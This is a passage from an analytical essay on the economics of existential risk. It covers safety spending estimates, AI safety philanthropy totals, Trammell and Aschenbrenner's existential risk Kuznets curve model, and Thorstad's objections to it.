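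The weakest estimate is again the effect on risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This illustrates what a reduction of 0.1 percentage points means but provides no evidence that the programme would achieve it. If the true figure were below 0.06 points, the programme would fail their most conservative test. They are also far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce risk. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points, about one-twentieth of their figure. That difference largely explains why their programme passes a cost-benefit test when the risk is modest and Jones's baseline does not.

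A package can also pass a cost-benefit test even if some of its parts would fail alone. Shulman and Thornley address this concern for the pandemic measures, which make up over 90% of the itemised cost. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. Shulman and Thornley offer no separate calculation for AI or nuclear weapons.

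Their calculation leaves out the lives of people in other countries and the harm from catastrophes that kill fewer than 5 billion people. Including either would strengthen the case. It also leaves out giving up or delaying a profitable technology, which is the costliest way to improve safety. The programme consists of measures a government can add to its budget, so we can infer little from its cost about how much growth a society should sacrifice.

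### What people spend now

The most recent figures cover philanthropy for AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists donations by the main grantmakers, the largest of which is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking writes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that the organization committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field.

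| Spending | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $168 million | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 (Manifund) | $351 million | The same three areas |
| Eight funders, 2025 (Manifund) | about $570 million | Mostly AI safety grants, some of them counted twice |
| Thirteen funders, 2026, expected (Manifund) | about $1.85 billion | As above, but includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving for catastrophic risks in general |
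| United States, biosecurity, 2019 (Shulman and Thornley) | about $3 billion | Much of it unsuited to the worst biological threats |

The two totals are sums of Manifund's estimates for individual funders. Some of the 2026 money may not arrive this year. For example, the estimate includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its AI resilience grants. The totals leave out most government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety research. They would therefore be a lower bound on global spending if not for the double counting and the part of Coefficient Giving's billion that will go to other risks.

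Even so, the expected total for 2026 equals only about 0.006% of American GDP, and not all of the donors are American. The corrected rough product of 0.18% is 30 times that total, and Jones's recommendation of at least 1% of GDP, over $310 billion a year, is nearly 170 times that total. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," he told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school. In slides from August 2025, Jones called a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, straightforward to justify.

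The gap for AI looks much smaller under Shulman and Thornley's programme, which sets aside at most $1 billion a year for AI safety and governance. Philanthropists alone may now be spending about that much. Most of the programme's shortfall is in pandemic prevention, which would cost about $30 billion a year. Whether AI safety needs $1 billion a year or $100 billion depends on how much the next billion would achieve, which neither calculation measures.

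### If income doubles

Growth changes the best share because it changes the value of life. With v at 4.5 today, doubling consumption raises it to 5.2 if γ is 1, to 6.1 if γ is 1.25, and to 10 if γ is 2. Forty years of life, worth 180 years of consumption today, are then worth 208, 244 or 400 years of the new, higher consumption. If effectiveness and risk stay the same, the rough product rises from 1.8% to 2.1%, 2.4% or 4.0%.

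But effectiveness may change as incomes rise. A society with twice the income can buy twice as much safety with the same share of it, and the extra purchases may achieve less. The next table uses Jones's equation for how spending reduces risk, with a 10% risk over ten years and the cost counted in full. The last two columns compare a fixed price of safety with one that doubles when incomes double. The price might double if safety depends mainly on the work of skilled people, whose pay rises with everyone else's.

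| Curvature, γ | Best share today | Income doubles, price of safety stays fixed | Income and price of safety both double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 15.2% | 19.7% |
| 1.25 | 17.4% | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 15.8% | 18.3% | 24.3% |

Spending on safety rises in dollar terms in every case. But if the price of safety stays fixed, the share of income spent on it falls unless γ is well above 1, even though life has become more valuable relative to consumption. At a fixed price, a richer society can buy much more protection without spending a larger share of its income.

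In these figures, the danger also stays at 10% while income doubles. If the technology that made people richer had doubled the danger to 20%, the best share would rise to 19.8% instead of falling to 15.2%, with γ at 1 and a fixed price of safety.

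## How a society that weighs consumption against danger behaves as it grows

Growth raises both income and danger, and a society can respond to both every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model that response over centuries. Their model has one kind of consumption, one hazard rate and a planner who decides only how much consumption to give up for safety.

### The pieces of the model

The technology level, A, is the most a society could consume if it gave up nothing for safety. The consumed share, x, is the fraction of this that it actually consumes, so consumption is

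C = Ax.

A society lowers x both when it spends money on safety and when it bans a dangerous product.

Technology grows at a constant rate, g, whatever the planner does, though the planner can stop people from using an invention.

The hazard rate depends on both technology and the consumed share:

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β.

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. The danger elasticity, α, is the percentage rise in the hazard rate when technology rises 1% and the consumed share stays fixed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume α is positive, which grants pessimists the claim that new technology always adds to the danger unless policy changes. The safety elasticity, β, is the percentage fall in the hazard rate when the consumed share falls 1%.

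They assume that β is above 1, so that safety has diminishing returns. With β at 2, giving up the first tenth of possible consumption removes 19% of the original hazard, and giving up the second tenth removes another 17%.

They also assume that β is greater than α. A society whose technology is advancing can then always make itself safer by freezing its consumption and devoting all its new capacity to safety. Suppose that α is 1, β is 2 and technology doubles. If people keep consuming everything they can, the hazard rate doubles. If they hold consumption where it was, x falls to a half, which divides the hazard rate by four. Together with the doubling from technology, this leaves the hazard rate at half its original level. If β were no greater than α, the society could become safer only by reducing its consumption.

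This assumption matters most for dangers that come from knowledge. A forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* reports his objection to Aschenbrenner's earlier model, in which consumption drives existential risk. Thorstad thinks the most worrying risks plausibly come from technological growth instead. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a forum post on the earlier model, answers this kind of objection by pointing out that ideas in research papers do no direct damage. For example, a civilisation could know how to make nuclear weapons and never build any. The post's author is less sure that nuclear weapons are much like a consumption good.

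In the 2024 model, technology raises the hazard rate directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers Thorstad. It answers him only in part, because the model still requires that giving up consumption can offset whatever danger new knowledge brings. That is doubtful for a weapon that a few people could build in secret, however little everyone else consumed.

The last piece is the planner, who maximises expected welfare, discounted at the rate ρ. Utility in each year is

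u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ).

This is the same standard utility function as before, with consumption measured in multiples of the level at which life is just worth living. After an existential catastrophe, utility is zero forever.

### When giving up consumption is worthwhile

Suppose the planner considers giving up 1% of this year's consumption. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ), so losing 0.01C costs 0.01 × C^(1−γ) in welfare. In return the hazard rate falls by β percent, which lowers the probability of a catastrophe this year by 0.01 × βδ. A catastrophe would destroy V, the expected discounted welfare of the whole future. The planner therefore goes on giving up consumption until

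C^(1−γ) = β × δ × V.

This is the same balance as in Jones's model of safety spending. Dividing V by C^(1−γ) expresses the value of the future in years of current consumption. Call this W. The rule becomes

δ = 1/(β × W).

This is the highest hazard rate the planner will tolerate. If the hazard rate is below this limit even when people consume everything they can, the planner gives up no consumption, because the added safety would be worth less than the consumption lost. Otherwise the planner cuts the consumed share until the hazard rate equals the limit.

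### Why the hazard rate rises and then falls

While people consume everything they can, consumption grows at rate g and the hazard rate grows at rate αg. Meanwhile, the planner tolerates less and less danger, because W rises with income for the same reasons that the relative value of a life-year does.

The hazard rate rises while the rate the planner will tolerate falls, so the two must eventually meet. The planner then begins to lower the consumed share, and the hazard rate falls along with the tolerated rate. This rise and fall in the hazard rate as a society grows richer is called an existential risk Kuznets curve. Only the level of technology changes along the curve, while the planner's values and the formula for danger stay the same.

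Two conditions determine how fast the hazard rate falls in the long run. With γ above 1, utility has a ceiling, so V levels off. The planner's rule then makes the hazard rate fall γ − 1 times as fast as consumption grows. The hazard function supplies the other condition. Putting C/A in place of x turns it into

δ = δ̄ C^β / A^(β−α),

so the hazard rate changes by β times the growth rate of consumption, minus (β−α)g. Both conditions hold only if consumption grows at

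(β−α)g / (β+γ−1)

and the hazard rate falls at

(β−α)(γ−1)g / (β+γ−1).

If the hazard rate keeps falling by a constant percentage, cumulative risk stays finite, so civilisation has some chance of lasting for ever. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard rate does not fall fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite.

The rise and fall do not depend on this exact formula. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove for a much wider class of hazard functions that if γ is above 1 and consumption grows without limit, the planner drives the hazard rate to zero. Lasting survival also depends on how quickly the rate falls.

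### A numerical example

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with ρ at 2%, γ at 1.5, g at 2%, α at 1 and β at 2. Their simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and its 75th year represents the present. They set today's hazard rate at about 0.1%, an often-cited figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. They value a year of life at four years of consumption, less than the six that Jones uses for Americans, because their figure covers every country advanced enough to deploy dangerous technology.

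With these values, the future is worth about 210 years of today's consumption. Giving up 1% of this year's consumption would lower the hazard rate by about 0.002 percentage points, which is worth 0.45% of a year's consumption. That is less than half of what was given up, so the planner spends nothing on safety. The tolerated hazard rate today is about 0.24%, more than twice the actual rate.

Solving the model from today onward gives this path:

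| Years from today | Possible consumption (today = 1) | Consumed share | Actual consumption (today = 1) | Hazard rate, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.11% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 100% | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.0 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 7.4 | 39% | 2.9 | 0.12% |
| 200 | 55 | 11% | 6.3 | 0.08% |
| 300 | 403 | 3% | 14 | 0.05% |

The hazard rate peaks after about 25 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose δ̄, α and β partly to put the peak there and make the graph easy to read, so the date is not a forecast.

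They calculate that civilisation has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself. The planner achieves this while caring little about the distant future.

More than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the hazard rate peaks. The chance of a catastrophe in the 25 years before the peak is under 4%. The hazard rate takes about a century to return to today's level, and in the long run it falls by 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. A time of perils that ended this way would last for many centuries.

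### Spending nothing while the danger grows

The planner in the example spends nothing on safety until the hazard rate peaks, after which it falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this does not match the past century, when spending on existential safety rose from almost nothing while the danger probably grew too.

While the hazard rate is low, giving up even the first 1% of consumption isn't worth it because it reduces the danger too little. With β at 2, it lowers the hazard rate by only 2%, even though the first precautions might be cheap and obvious in practice.

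Their repair is to make the first precautions far more effective. They multiply the hazard function by

(1 − (1−x)^ε) / x,

where ε is a number between one half and 1. In their illustration ε is 0.6. Giving up the first 1% of consumption then lowers the hazard rate by 7%, and the next 1% lowers it by a further 4%. The very first dollar reduces the hazard so much for its cost that some spending is worthwhile as soon as the future has any value. The planner now starts early and gradually gives up more, while technology still pushes the hazard rate up, and the curve has a rounded peak.

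As the consumed share approaches zero, the added term approaches the constant ε, so the long-run growth rates stay the same. With the repair, the model can allow for a period in which spending and danger rise together, but it doesn't imply one, because the hazard rate would fall from the start under other functions in which the first precautions are very effective.

### Whether people would give up almost everything

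In the example, the share of potential consumption that society actually consumes shrinks by 1.2% a year in the long run. After 200 years, society gives up 89% of what it could consume, and the share it consumes keeps falling toward zero.

Even so, actual consumption never falls. It is more than six times today's level by then and still growing by about 0.8% a year. Much of the sacrifice could also consist of products that never reach the market, which people may hardly miss. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that one of the main ways in which growth reduces risk is that it "hastens the day when regulation is severe."

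The assumption about technology is harder to accept. In the model, possible consumption keeps growing at 2% a year even when people consume only 3% of it. But a firm has little reason to develop a product it expects the government to ban, and a society that devotes nearly all its capacity to safety would presumably direct its research there too. The earlier version of the paper let the planner divide research between consumption and safety technology, but the 2024 version leaves that choice out.

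### The same problem in models of pollution

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard function closely resembles the pollution function in Stokey's earlier model, in which a society with a given potential output chooses how clean its production techniques are. In the notation used here, output is Ax and pollution is Ax^β, with β above 1. This is the hazard function with α equal to 1. Poor societies use the dirtiest techniques, so their pollution grows in step with output. Richer ones use cleaner techniques, but pollution falls in the long run only if γ is above 1, which is also the condition for lasting survival.

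The main difference from pollution is that a catastrophe destroys the whole future at once instead of making each year somewhat worse, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner must also keep track of V, the value of that future.

In *Economic Growth and the Environment*, Brock and Taylor (2004) compared models like Stokey's with what pollution control has cost in practice. Because cleaning up becomes more expensive the further it goes, the share of potential output that Stokey's society spends on it approaches 100%, which they call "an uncomfortable conclusion". Most estimates put the actual cost for the United States at no more than 1–2% of GDP, even though emissions of three major pollutants per unit of output fell by about 90% between 1940 and 1998. With Stokey's values, including a β of 3, pollution control cuts economic growth from 4% a year to 1.6%. Brock and Taylor consider this 60%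 reduction far too high. In the existential risk example, growth falls by the same proportion, from 2% to 0.8%.

They attribute much of the problem to the low value of β. When they raise it to 50 and adjust the model to fit American pollution, growth falls only from 2% to 1.94%.

### How much depends on the safety elasticity

A higher β also makes the existential risk model more believable. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner estimate β from Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme. The programme would cost 0.064% of the world's consumption over ten years and, if it worked as well as Shulman and Thornley assume, would lower the risk by at least 5.4%, which makes β at least 87. In Jones's baseline, spending 1% of GDP for a decade lowers the risk by about 3.3%, which implies a much lower β of about 3.4 for the first money spent.

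The next table keeps the other values from the example and changes only β.

| Safety elasticity, β | Long-run fall in the consumed share, per year | Time for the share to halve | Consumption growth, per year | Fall in the hazard rate, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, as in the example | 1.2% | 58 years | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 3.4, from Jones's baseline | 0.77% | 90 years | 1.2% | 0.62% |
| 87, from Shulman and Thornley's programme | 0.034% | 2,000 years | 1.97% | 0.98% |

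At 87, safety slows growth imperceptibly, and the hazard rate falls more than twice as fast as in the example. The share consumed still falls toward zero, but over thousands of years.

However, a β of 87 is inconsistent with a hazard rate of 0.1%. If the future is worth about 210 years of consumption, the planner would tolerate a hazard rate of only 1/(87 × 210), or 0.0055% a year. A society that behaved like the planner would already have spent enough to reduce the danger to roughly a twentieth of the assumed level. In the example, a β somewhat above 4 is enough to make spending on safety worthwhile today. So if safety is as cheap as Shulman and Thornley believe and the danger is as large as Stern's figure, real societies are not behaving like the planner. Shulman and Thornley also conclude this, arguing that current policy is far from the best available.

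β may also be high only at first. Shulman and Thornley's figures describe a tiny sacrifice spent on what they consider the best projects, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the estimate is not evidence that the elasticity is constant. The long-run rates in the table depend on how much more consumption a society must give up for added safety when it has already given up most of what it could consume. No society has been in that position, so there are no data to estimate this from.

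### Ways to become safer without giving up ever more

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also try a hazard function based on redundant safeguards. Each unit of consumption carries some risk, and each safeguard multiplies that risk by the same fraction. If safeguards fail independently and one halves the risk, two cut it to a quarter. Society can then make the risk from each unit fall exponentially by adding safeguards at a steady pace. The consumed share still approaches zero, but ever more slowly. In the long run, it halves each time the elapsed time doubles. With γ at 1.5 and growth at 2%, the hazard rate eventually falls by 1% a year.

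The assumption that safeguards fail independently is strong. A design flaw shared by every safeguard, or a war that disabled them all, would remove much of the protection that the formula predicts.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's general results imply that, with γ at 1.5, the consumed share must go to zero unless, at some stage, each 1% advance in technology itself makes the world safer by about half a percent or more. The example assumes instead that advances in technology make the world more dangerous.

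Technology does seem to have helped reduce pollution. In Brock and Taylor's *The Green Solow model* (2010), pollution rises and then falls without any increase in the share of output spent on cleaning up. A poor economy grows quickly at first, and pollution rises with output. As the economy matures, growth slows while pollution-control technology keeps improving, so pollution falls. The fall does not depend on greater willingness to pay. If existential risk followed the same course, a falling hazard rate would not show that wealth had made people more careful. Accordingly, in the abstract of their 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner list "technological solutions" and a wealth-driven Kuznets curve as separate ways in which growth can reduce risk.

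The 2024 model also assumes that sacrificing consumption reduces risk only in the year of the sacrifice, because the hazard rate depends only on the current technology level and the current consumed share. A planner who relaxed for a year would get no benefit that year from earlier sacrifices, and one who had been careless for a century could catch up at once. This assumption fits a ban, which protects people only while it is in force, better than it fits research, which can keep people safer after the year in which it is funded.

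Gan's model of AI development treats safety as a stock of knowledge that reduces the hazard from every later system. A society that built up this stock could become safer each year while spending the same share of its income, or a smaller one. But Gan also allows for knowledge that loses value as AI systems become more capable, in which case the society must keep replacing it just to stay as safe as it was.

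## When safety outpaces danger, and when it does not

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, civilisation has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself. Lasting survival is possible in their model only if safety measures can offset the danger from new technology, willingness to pay for safety rises quickly enough with income, and technology keeps growing.

### Becoming safer without becoming poorer

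The safety elasticity, β, must exceed the danger elasticity, α, for safety to outpace danger. If people froze their consumption at today's level and put all further growth into safety, the hazard rate would fall by (β−α)g a year, which is 2% in the example. Cumulative risk would be today's hazard rate of 0.11% divided by 2%, or about 5.5%, so civilisation would have about a 95% chance of never destroying itself. The planner accepts a 65% chance because consumption can then keep growing.

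If β equals α, technology drops out of the formula and the hazard rate depends only on consumption. If both are 2 and today's hazard rate is still 0.11% a year, the planner would let consumption grow for about 17 years, to roughly 40% above today's level, and then hold it there permanently. The hazard rate would then stay at about 0.22% a year, giving civilisation a 12% chance of surviving the next thousand years and no chance of surviving for ever.

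If β is below α, the hazard rate rises even when consumption stays level. With α at 3 and β at 2, it would rise by 2% a year, and people would have to consume 1% less every year just to stop the rise. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this endless decline in consumption "the destruction of civilization by other means".

### Why γ has to be above 1

A society that can afford safety may still choose too little of it. The planner tolerates a hazard rate of 1/(β × W), where W is the value of the future measured in years of current consumption. Cumulative risk stays finite only if W grows clearly faster than linearly with time.

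When γ is below 1, W levels off. Utility has no ceiling, so the future becomes more valuable as consumption grows, but the value of a further 1% of consumption rises at the same rate. The planner therefore accepts a constant hazard rate, which is (1 − γ) × 1% a year with the example's other values.

When γ equals 1, each extra 1% of consumption is always worth the same, and the value of the future grows by a fixed amount each year. W then grows in proportion to time, t, and the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t. The yearly risks still add up without limit, as they did for the imaginary society whose hazard rate fell to a half, a third and then a quarter of its starting level.

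When γ is above 1, an extra 1% of consumption is worth less and less as consumption grows, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling. W then grows exponentially, which is fast enough for safety to outpace danger.

| Curvature, γ | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year | None |
| 0.9 | Settles at 0.1% a year | None |
| 1 | Falls like 1/t, to roughly 0.1% a year after 1,000 years | None |
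| 1.25 | Halves every 310 years | Above zero |
| 1.5, as in the example | Halves every 170 years | About 65% |
| 2 | Halves every 100 years | Above zero |

When γ is 1, catastrophe is eventually certain whatever the discount rate, but it can be a long way off. At a discount rate of 2%, the chance of survival roughly halves each time the elapsed time doubles. A civilisation that reached its thousandth year would have a 50% chance of reaching its two-thousandth and about one chance in a thousand of reaching its millionth. If the discount rate were the Treasury's 0.5%, its chance of reaching the millionth year would rise to about a fifth.

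The hazard rate also doesn't change dramatically as γ crosses 1. At 0.99 it settles at 0.01% a year, and at 1.01 it halves every 7,000 years, so nobody could tell the two societies apart for centuries. This matters because there is evidence for values of γ on both sides of 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Raj Chetty's work on labour supply to support a γ above 1, although the average in his study was about 1.

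### How fast technology has to grow

Once the planner has begun to give up consumption, the hazard rate in the example eventually falls by 0.2% for every 1% that technology grows. Steady growth of 2% a year is therefore enough for survival. But growth might slow down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a technology level that grows only like t^k, so that each doubling of the elapsed time multiplies it by 2^k. The hazard rate then falls like 1/t^(0.2k), and cumulative risk is finite only if 0.2k is above 1. So k must be above 5. In general, survival requires

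k > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1)).

(The December 2024 draft prints α − β in place of β − α, a slip that would make the threshold negative.)

With k at 5, technology grows by 5% a year in year 100, 1% in year 500 and 0.5% in year 1,000. Growth can therefore fall towards zero, as long as it falls slowly. The threshold for k rises to 9 if γ is 1.25 and falls to 3 if γ is 2.

More effective safety measures help only up to a point. With β at 87 and γ at 1.5, k must still be above 2. The limit is then the planner's willingness to pay, which rises only as consumption does. At this γ, the tolerated hazard rate falls like one over the square root of consumption, so consumption must grow faster than t². Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove a similar requirement for a much wider class of hazard functions.

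A society that cared more about its distant future could survive with much slower growth. If people in the example held their consumption constant, k would only have to be above 1. The threshold of 5 is therefore what an impatient planner needs to choose enough safety, not a technical limit on how safe a society can become.

### When consumption should stop growing

The planner does not always want consumption to grow forever. In a test from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's general results, consumption is held at some high level while technology advances and every gain goes to safety. If giving up a little more consumption would still raise welfare more through added safety than it lowered welfare through lost consumption, consumption should never settle that high. If this is true at all sufficiently high levels, consumption should not grow without limit.

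In the running example, technology eventually makes any fixed level of consumption almost harmless, so the planner always lets consumption rise. When β equals α, technology never does this, and consumption stops growing about 40% above today's level. In that case, a planner with a discount rate of 0.5% would immediately cut consumption to 13% below today's level. A lower discount rate makes the future more valuable, so it can turn endless consumption growth into stagnation but never the reverse.

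This result does not support halting research, because technology can keep advancing while consumption stays flat. Under fairly mild assumptions, whenever the planner should stop consumption growth, the hazard rate stays above zero even after growth stops, and catastrophe is eventually certain. The planner stops growth in these cases because safety measures cannot remove the danger that further consumption would bring.

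### Danger that grows with the size of the economy

Aschenbrenner derived the survival conditions differently in his original model, which he drafted in 2019. People in that model either work or do research, and they do so for either consumption or safety. Research produces ideas that raise output per worker. Because research has diminishing returns, output per worker keeps growing only if the population, and with it the number of researchers, keeps growing.

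The hazard rate depends on total consumption, C, and total safety output, H. In letters chosen to avoid confusion with α and β, the formula is

δ = δ̄ C^p / H^q.

A 1% rise in total consumption raises the hazard rate by p percent, and a 1% rise in total safety output lowers it by q percent. Aschenbrenner uses totals instead of amounts per person because risks such as the escape of an engineered virus depend on how much hazardous technology exists in the world, regardless of population.

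If a society always devotes the same share of its workers and researchers to safety, C and H grow at the same rate. The hazard rate then falls if q is larger than p and rises without limit if p is larger than q. A planner can do better by moving people into safety as incomes grow. How much better depends on r, the percentage by which output per worker eventually rises when the population rises by 1%.

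| Strength of the danger | Fixed share for safety | Planner, γ of 1 or less | Planner, γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is below q | Survival possible | Survival possible | Survival possible |
| p is between q and (1 + r)q | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Survival possible |
| p is above (1 + r)q | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

To see why nothing helps in the bottom row, suppose the population grows by 1% a year and r is 0.5. If consumption per person stays level, total consumption grows by 1% a year, which raises the hazard rate by p percent. Even with nearly everyone working on safety, safety output grows by only 1.5% a year in the long run, which lowers the hazard rate by 1.5q percent. If p is above 1.5q, the hazard rate keeps rising.

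Stopping population growth would not solve the problem, because output per worker would also stop growing and the hazard rate would stay the same. People could contain the danger only by consuming less and less until life was no longer worth living. Aschenbrenner calls this case the economist's version of the Doomsday Argument, which holds that humanity is likely to end relatively soon.

He thinks the top row probably doesn't describe the real world. Existential risk seems to have risen over the past century, even though people went from spending almost nothing on safety to spending something. If the formula is right, p must be above q. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a similar observation about spending, citing Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think this greatly underestimates what people give up for safety,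 because it leaves out regulation and measures that also prevent smaller disasters.

The evidence for choosing between the other two rows is much weaker. Aschenbrenner cites a range for r of 0.5 to 2, so catastrophe is unavoidable if p exceeds a threshold that lies between 1.5 and 3 times q. He finds this case "surprisingly possible", but sets it aside because lasting survival would then be impossible under any policy. With p at 0.4 and q at 0.3, the hazard rate in his simulation rises and then falls.

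The bottom row depends on the assumption that the economy cannot keep growing without an ever-larger population. If output per worker could grow while the population stayed constant, people could keep their consumption constant and put every gain into safety. Total consumption would then stay constant too, and the hazard rate would fall whatever the values of p and q. The 2024 model avoids this problem because its technology grows by itself. Catastrophe is still unavoidable in that model when β is no greater than α, because technology adds to the danger even when consumption does not rise.

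### What a safety elasticity of 87 would mean

If β were as high as the 87 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive from Shulman and Thornley's programme, it would almost certainly be above α. An α of 87 would mean that a 1% advance in technology more than doubles the danger.

The programme would leave 99.936% of world consumption and at most 94.6% of existential risk, so β is at least

ln(0.946) / ln(0.99936) = 86.7.

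If this elasticity were constant, giving up 1% of consumption would remove 58% of existential risk, and giving up 5%, or $3.6 trillion of the roughly $72.5 trillion the world consumes each year, would remove about 99%. This is hard to believe, because spending beyond the programme's $400 billion would have to go to less promising projects.

The estimate is better evidence that safety has diminishing returns. If every dollar worked as well as the programme's, giving up 1.2% of consumption would remove the entire risk. No spending can remove more than that, so returns must diminish somewhere. Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim that this conclusion would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of 1,000. But by their figures, the argument would fail if the programme were more than about 85 times less effective than estimated, because it would then lower risk by a smaller percentage than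 it lowered consumption.

They also say they don't need to take a view on the size of the risk, because β depends only on the proportion of it that the programme removes. But they calculate that proportion by dividing an assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points by an assumed risk of 1.85%. If the same programme removed 0.1 percentage points from a risk of 10%, β would be about 16.

An elasticity of 16 would still be generous. But like the 3.4 from Jones's baseline, it describes only the first money a society spends on safety. Long-run survival depends on how much the last precautions achieve. No one has measured α, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner set it to 1 to illustrate the curve.

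### Elasticities that change over time

Even precise measurements of today's elasticities would not settle whether safety will outpace danger, because the elasticities may change. Safety research may achieve little at first and a great deal later, for instance if mature and reliable AI systems make other dangers much easier to detect and contain. Today's figures would then imply certain catastrophe for a society that could survive. The opposite error is also possible if cheap precautions make β look high now but a later invention defeats them all.

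Societies can also change what they consume. Aschenbrenner's original formula treats every unit of consumption as equally dangerous, so in the worst case people have to choose between extinction and misery. But a society could ban a few dangerous technologies and move their workers into harmless industries. People might then live almost as well as before, with much less risk. The 2024 model partly allows for this, since the planner can lower the consumed share by banning particular products, but each further step away from danger still reduces consumption according to a fixed formula.

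The planner in the model also knows the elasticities, whereas real governments would have to guess them. Modest errors in both directions might do little harm, but a government that consistently overestimated how well its precautions worked would spend too little on safety as the danger grew.

These problems don't change the effect of wealth on willingness to pay. But whether a richer society would sacrifice enough to survive forever depends on details of the formula that no one can check.

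### Thorstad's objections

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) considers the existential risk Kuznets curve probably the best argument that danger will give way to safety, but he finds it unconvincing. He asks whether preventing a catastrophe today is astronomically valuable, which he thinks requires a fairly short period of danger followed by very low risk. According to the forum *Summary* of his later paper, that means less than 50 centuries of danger, then a risk below 1% a century. The curve in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example would be quick enough, reaching that level in about 700 years, but Thorstad doubts that the real world will follow it.

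Thorstad objects that technology, not consumption, drives the gravest dangers, by which he means rogue AI and sophisticated bioterrorism, though he accepts that consumption drives climate change. He adds that Aschenbrenner could not fix the original model just by replacing consumption with technology in the formula for danger. Technology also helps produce safety, so a proof about consumption may not carry over.

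This mathematical complaint does not apply to the 2024 model, which allows for survival even though technology raises the hazard rate directly. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not answer Thorstad's doubt that safety work can provide enough protection. His example is asteroids. Stockpiling food would help people survive an impact, but full protection requires the ability to deflect a large asteroid. Ord and others oppose developing that ability, because people could also use it for mining or war and might steer an asteroid towards Earth. More workers cannot remove the danger with today's technology, and more research might increase it. In the 2024 model's terms, β might not exceed α in this case.

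One such case could be enough to make catastrophe certain, because the hazard rates of separate dangers add up. Suppose a danger accounts for only a hundredth of today's hazard rate, grows by 2% a year and cannot be reduced by giving up consumption. After 230 years, that danger alone would be as large as today's entire hazard rate, however well society had controlled the others. A secret weapons programme might be like this. Even Trammell and Aschenbrenner's general results exclude such a danger, because they assume that the hazard rate would fall to zero if society gave up all consumption.

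Thorstad's remaining objection is that real societies may not choose the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that their results depend on policy eventually balancing consumption against safety as the planner does. Without that adjustment, growth makes the danger worse. If society always gave up the same share of possible consumption, the hazard rate in their example would double every 35 years. In Aschenbrenner's original model, the hazard rate would double about every 350 years, given his illustrative p and q and 2% annual growth.

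## Faster progress when existing technologies are the danger

Existing nuclear arsenals endanger the world every year, whether or not anyone invents a new weapon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such danger state risk, meaning risk that lasts as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. A society can reduce it through an acceleration, which means passing through the same sequence of technologies faster. (Developing something new can also be dangerous, as when an experiment goes wrong, but that risk responds differently to speed.)

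### Adding up risk by level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that one can add up cumulative risk over levels of technology instead of over time. The risk at each level is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time society spends there:

X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA.

Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances as it passes level A, so 1/Ȧ is the time each unit of progress takes. Faster progress shrinks 1/Ȧ and leaves δ(A) unchanged.

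Suppose a society faces an annual hazard rate of 0.1% for 50 years, 0.3% for the next 100, 0.1% for another 50, and none after that. Its cumulative risk is 0.4, which gives it a 67% chance of survival. If it moved through every stage twice as fast, cumulative risk would be 0.2 and the chance of survival 82%. If it doubled its speed only during the first stage, it would enter the most dangerous stage 25 years sooner, but cumulative risk would still fall to 0.375.

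People living through the first stage might see this last acceleration as a mistake, because it would triple the hazard rate 25 years early. In slides on their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this impression an "illusion of risky growth". But the extra danger in those years is real, and they accept that concern for the near future can be a reason to slow technology down.

If cumulative risk is finite, any acceleration lowers it and makes lasting survival more likely. If it is infinite, catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary acceleration cannot change that because it removes only a finite amount of risk.

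A permanent acceleration can sometimes make lasting survival possible. Suppose the hazard rate is 1/A, where A is the level of technology, and technology rises by one unit a year. The hazard rate then falls like 1/t, which is too slow for lasting survival because cumulative risk grows without limit. If technology grew like t² instead, the hazard rate would fall like 1/t² and cumulative risk would be finite. Doubling the speed of progress at every level of technology would not be enough, because it would halve a cumulative risk that is infinite, leaving it infinite.

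These results assume that everything affecting the hazard rate speeds up together, safety measures included.

### Leads that last and leads that fade

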